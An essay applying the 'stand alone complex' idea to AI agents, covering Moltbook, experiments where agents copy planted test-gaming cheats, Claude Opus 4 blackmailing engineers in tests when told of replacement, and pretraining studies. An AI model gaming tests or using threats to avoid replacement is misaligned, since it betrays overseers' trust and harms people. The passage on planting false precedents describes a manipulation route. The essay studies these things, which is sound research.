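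In August 2016, children at an apartment complex in Greenville, South Carolina, said that clowns had tried to lure them into the woods. Police found no evidence of clowns. Over the next two months, similar reports came from most American states and several other countries. Many were hoaxes or mistakes, but some people did dress as clowns to frighten others, and police made a number of arrests. In *A Blossoming Strand of Fear*, a post in her cyberpunk newsletter, Mann quoted the strict definition from Wikipedia and then called the episode "arguably a stand-alone complex."

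People who reported clowns were repeating a story, while those who dressed up as clowns were acting it out. Granovetter's model also applies to the reports, since people differ in how many times they must hear a rumor before they believe and repeat it. The people who dressed up fit the strict definition better than anyone else in these cases, if they thought the Greenville clowns were real and those clowns never existed. No one is known to have organized the whole wave, though some pranksters went out with friends.

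The claim that there was no original is less secure. Earlier that August, photographs of a sinister clown in Green Bay, Wisconsin, had attracted wide attention before the clown turned out to be publicity for a short film. Children around Boston had told stories much like those from Greenville in 1981, and frightening clowns were already familiar from novels and films. Halloween was also approaching, a common cause that put costumes in the shops and gave people a reason to wear them. By October, a prankster could also have been copying real pranksters from the news, just as the later members of the imaginary crowd copy real participants. Settling the matter would have required asking the first people who dressed up which clowns they had heard about and whether they believed those clowns were real.

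## Does the idea fit groups of AI agents?

Hardly anyone has applied the term to AI. Researchers who study groups of AI agents, meaning language models that take actions with tools over many steps, usually write about contagion, conformity and collusion instead. The main exception is a paper on crime, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, in which Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) use the name for a hypothetical future where criminals can buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box", packaged AI agents that run an illegal business with little human help. They take the name from the series, whose plot they describe as mass crime emerging "seemingly from nowhere", but their scenario is about automation and involves neither imitation nor a missing original. They say they picked "a rather pompous name" to show how far science fiction shapes people's ideas of AI risk. They found little sign of a shift towards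 this future in more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels.

The comparison is therefore more often available than made. Evidence from 2026 makes it possible to test.

### Religions and manifestos on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and started work on a secret language. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, noted that some people appeared to be hijacking the site and posing as AI.

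If the agents had done all this unprompted, Moltbook would be a good candidate for a stand alone complex, since thousands of agents with different owners would have formed a movement without a leader. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to test whether the agents had acted unprompted. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at set intervals (at least four hours on Moltbook) to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular times. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes the timing less regular.

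For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. A result of 0.3 means the gaps typically differ from their average by about 30 percent. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. The data covered 226,938 posts over fourteen days, but 82 percent of the accounts had posted fewer than five times, too few to classify. Li classed 15.3 percent of the remaining 9,838 accounts as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced. The rest fell in between.

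Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six viral themes and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. The accounts that started the themes of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all posted irregularly. The first manifesto against humanity came from an account in the ambiguous range, but such manifestos fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of all posts after a security breach took the site offline and owners had to log their agents in again. Li takes this drop as a sign that the manifestos depended on people.

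That last result is weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the starting account for only four of the themes, and clearly autonomous accounts were so rare that four accounts picked at random would include none about half the time. The shutdown is also weak evidence, because Li reports in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first and in another that autonomous ones did. The timing of a post can show when a person stepped in but not whose idea the post was, since an owner could write an interest in lobster religions into an agent's personality file and then let the agent post on schedule.

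Other evidence does support Li's general conclusion that people were behind much of the spectacle. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have, and the news site 404 Media reported that a flaw let people post as any agent they liked. Four accounts, which would have looked to a casual reader like part of a crowd, produced about 32 percent of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes all four to one operator, though the variety of their comments is some evidence against this.

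Moltbook's most famous episodes therefore resemble the blackmail in the series, except that people with their own aims posed as machines instead of as the Laughing Man. There may also have been a stand alone complex among the owners. Someone who read that the machines were rebelling, believed it, and told their own agent to join in would have been following a movement that other people had made up. Li's method can't show whether anyone did this, since it detects human influence but not the reason for it.

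One theme had a simpler explanation than agents copying one another. Before the shutdown, 17.2 percent of posts used phrases like "my human" for an agent's owner. The agents could all have taken the phrase from an instruction file supplied by Moltbook, which suggested they "share something you helped your human with today".

### An experiment with planted cheats

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) controlled what agents read, which nobody had done on Moltbook. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy a test, and allowed an agent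 to give up and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 that worked for three rounds. From the second round, each agent could open a record of the code its real teammates had just submitted, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

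But 33 percent had already cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence, given only to the teams, which said that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. The first cheats therefore had a common cause, and agents imitated each other later.

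In most of the other experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. The agents read that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, although no such teammate was working alongside them. In several of these experiments, the code came from a real agent that had cheated in the earlier teams, so an original did exist, but not where the agents would have taken it to be. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record and produced these rates of cheating:

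| OpenAI model | No cheat in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Each row is roughly a set of thresholds in Granovetter's sense, since it gives the share of agents that act after seeing a given number of others do so. People in a crowd have different characters, but the agents in a row are copies of one model, so the variation among them presumably comes from the problem and from chance. Susceptibility also differs between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

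The closest match to a missing original was a set of cheats that the experimenters wrote and no agent had committed. Agents copied these in 11 of 84 cases, compared with 48 of 84 for cheats written by a real agent. An agent can't check whether a teammate exists, so the difference probably comes from the code. Perhaps the agents found it easier to reuse code that looked like their own.

It is also unclear whether they were following anybody. In the first experiment, showing agents a working cheat with no named author raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and naming an accepted teammate as its source made no further difference. In another, agents copied a teammate's cheat somewhat more often than the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt. Approval mattered more, since a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater cut copying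 from 96 to 68 percent. Even so, many agents needed only to see a cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. These agents seem to have used the record as a precedent or as instructions, whereas the 39 attackers in the series apparently wanted to join someone's campaign.

Corrections worked best when they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid never told agents that the teammate in the record was invented, which would have been the most direct test of whether the agents depended on a false belief.

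Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, let each agent see the code of six neighbors, and planted one agent that cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. It reached 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbor and stayed at 2 percent among the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Imitation can spread through a large group of agents, but how far it spreads seems to depend heavily on the task.

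### Models that imitate fictional machines

The closest match to the strict definition may be AI models that imitate fiction. In tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told it could be replaced, and models from other companies behaved in similar ways. Euronews (2026) quotes Anthropic's later explanation that "the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil". If that is right, models built by rival companies, with no contact between them, were all imitating famous characters like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, rather than any real machine.

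*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the Anthropic researchers' reasons. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and is then trained further in how to behave. At the time of Claude 4, the safety part of that further training consisted mostly of ordinary chats. The researchers think that when a test instead gave the model tools and a dilemma, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs act, "most likely" from science fiction. In support, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

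They also trained a model on stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The drop doesn't establish that stories about AI caused the blackmail, because training on conversations in which Claude advised a user about the user's own ethical dilemma also sharply reduced misbehavior, and those conversations weren't stories about AI.

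Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers and users would want. They had generated training documents about AIs in situations similar to some of these scenarios, but not the others, to see whether any effect would carry over.

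| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The models evidently learned something about how to act from reading about AI. The evidence that stories of rogue machines make models go rogue is weaker. Adding such documents had a modest effect that didn't carry over to the held-back scenarios, and after further training, the model that read them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed factual discussion of AI too, and the added documents included imitation news reports and research papers. The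 models also only chose between two written options, which is very different from blackmailing an engineer.

Even if fiction is the cause, a model that treats a test as the start of a story may lack the mistaken belief that the strict definition requires, like the Tumblr users who knowingly invented *Goncharov*. It is also hard to say whether a model believes anything about HAL.

Kutasov and colleagues point out that the models in their experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published its account of the blackmail. Later models could have read about an AI that really did threaten people, even if only in a test. If they behaved the same way, they might be copying a real original, much as a late clown prankster could copy earlier pranksters from the news.

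### Copies that act alike without copying

AI agents differ from the people in the series mainly in how much the agents have in common from the start. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Copies of the same model have identical weights, so they tend to act alike in similar circumstances, even without contact with each other. If a thousand such agents do the same strange thing, their shared training and instructions may be enough to explain it.

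A shared arbitrary detail, such as the Laughing Man's logo, is one of the best clues that people are copying each other. It is a weaker clue among copies of one model, which might well invent the same symbol or name independently. Crustafarianism is a possible example. Moltbook's name suggests molting and the software's name suggests claws, so every agent on the forum had already seen names associated with crustaceans.

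Common cause and contagion can also be hard to separate. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay about very similar "spiral" personas that chatbots adopted with many users, found that the vast majority of cases began with ChatGPT 4o, which suggests a common cause in the model. But the essay also describes personas that guided users through setting them up on another company's model, which looks more like contagion. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an AI persona as a pattern that each new instance acts out without remembering what earlier instances did. Such a persona works rather like the Laughing Man's name, which anyone could take up without having met Aoi.

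*The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence of both processes. Agents drift from the roles their owners assign them toward behavior common in their training data, and also toward the kinds of posts that win upvotes. Only the drift toward upvotes requires contact with others. A fair test would give agents the same models and instructions as on Moltbook but an empty feed, then count how many started a religion. Vaid's experiments had a similar baseline of agents working alone, so they are better evidence of imitation than anything from Moltbook.

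The robot tanks in the series pool their memories, whereas copies of a model share their training but don't automatically share what happens in separate conversations. Vaid's results suggest that this matters. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh copy took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 percent against 32 percent. Kamiyama worried about people who exchange only fragments, but the fragments in these notes passed on very little of the habit.

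### Whether the group is an agent, and who answers for it

A group of AI agents might also become more than a set of individuals acting alike, with abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. Hammond and colleagues (2025) call this "emergent agency" in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* and list it as a risk factor.

Similar behavior is poor evidence of a shared goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes counting AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, and warns that two instances might behave alike while pursuing different goals. By that standard, a group would count as an agent only if it pursued some aim as a group, for instance if some members found another route when others were blocked. Vaid's networks showed no such group aim. Each agent was trying to finish its own assignment, and the cheating disappeared when the assignment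 changed. The Puppeteer in *Solid State Society*, which has a single plan formed from many people's wills, is much closer to an emergent agent than the 39 attackers are.

If a thousand copies of an AI agent have the same beliefs and desires, it may make more sense to count them as one agent acting in many places than as a group. The concept of a stand alone complex would then not apply, because it describes the behavior of many separate agents.

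When no member of a group intended the overall result, it is easier to assign responsibility by asking who controlled the causes. Each of the 39 attackers at least chose to attack the police chief. Vaid's agents also chose to cheat, in some sense, but a person wrote the sentence about acceptance, and the system approved work based on a faulty test. If the trouble comes from the weights, the developer has to change the model, because shutting down one misbehaving copy leaves every other copy with the same disposition. Whoever runs the shared record can do more if the trouble comes from imitation. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings from honest agents arrive before it is marked.

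Someone could also plant a bad precedent, as Gōda does in *2nd GIG* with an essay that was never written. Vaid's planted records show that this can work on AI agents without changing their weights or ordering them to cheat. The person who planted the record would be responsible for what followed, even though each agent would appear to have decided on its own to cheat.
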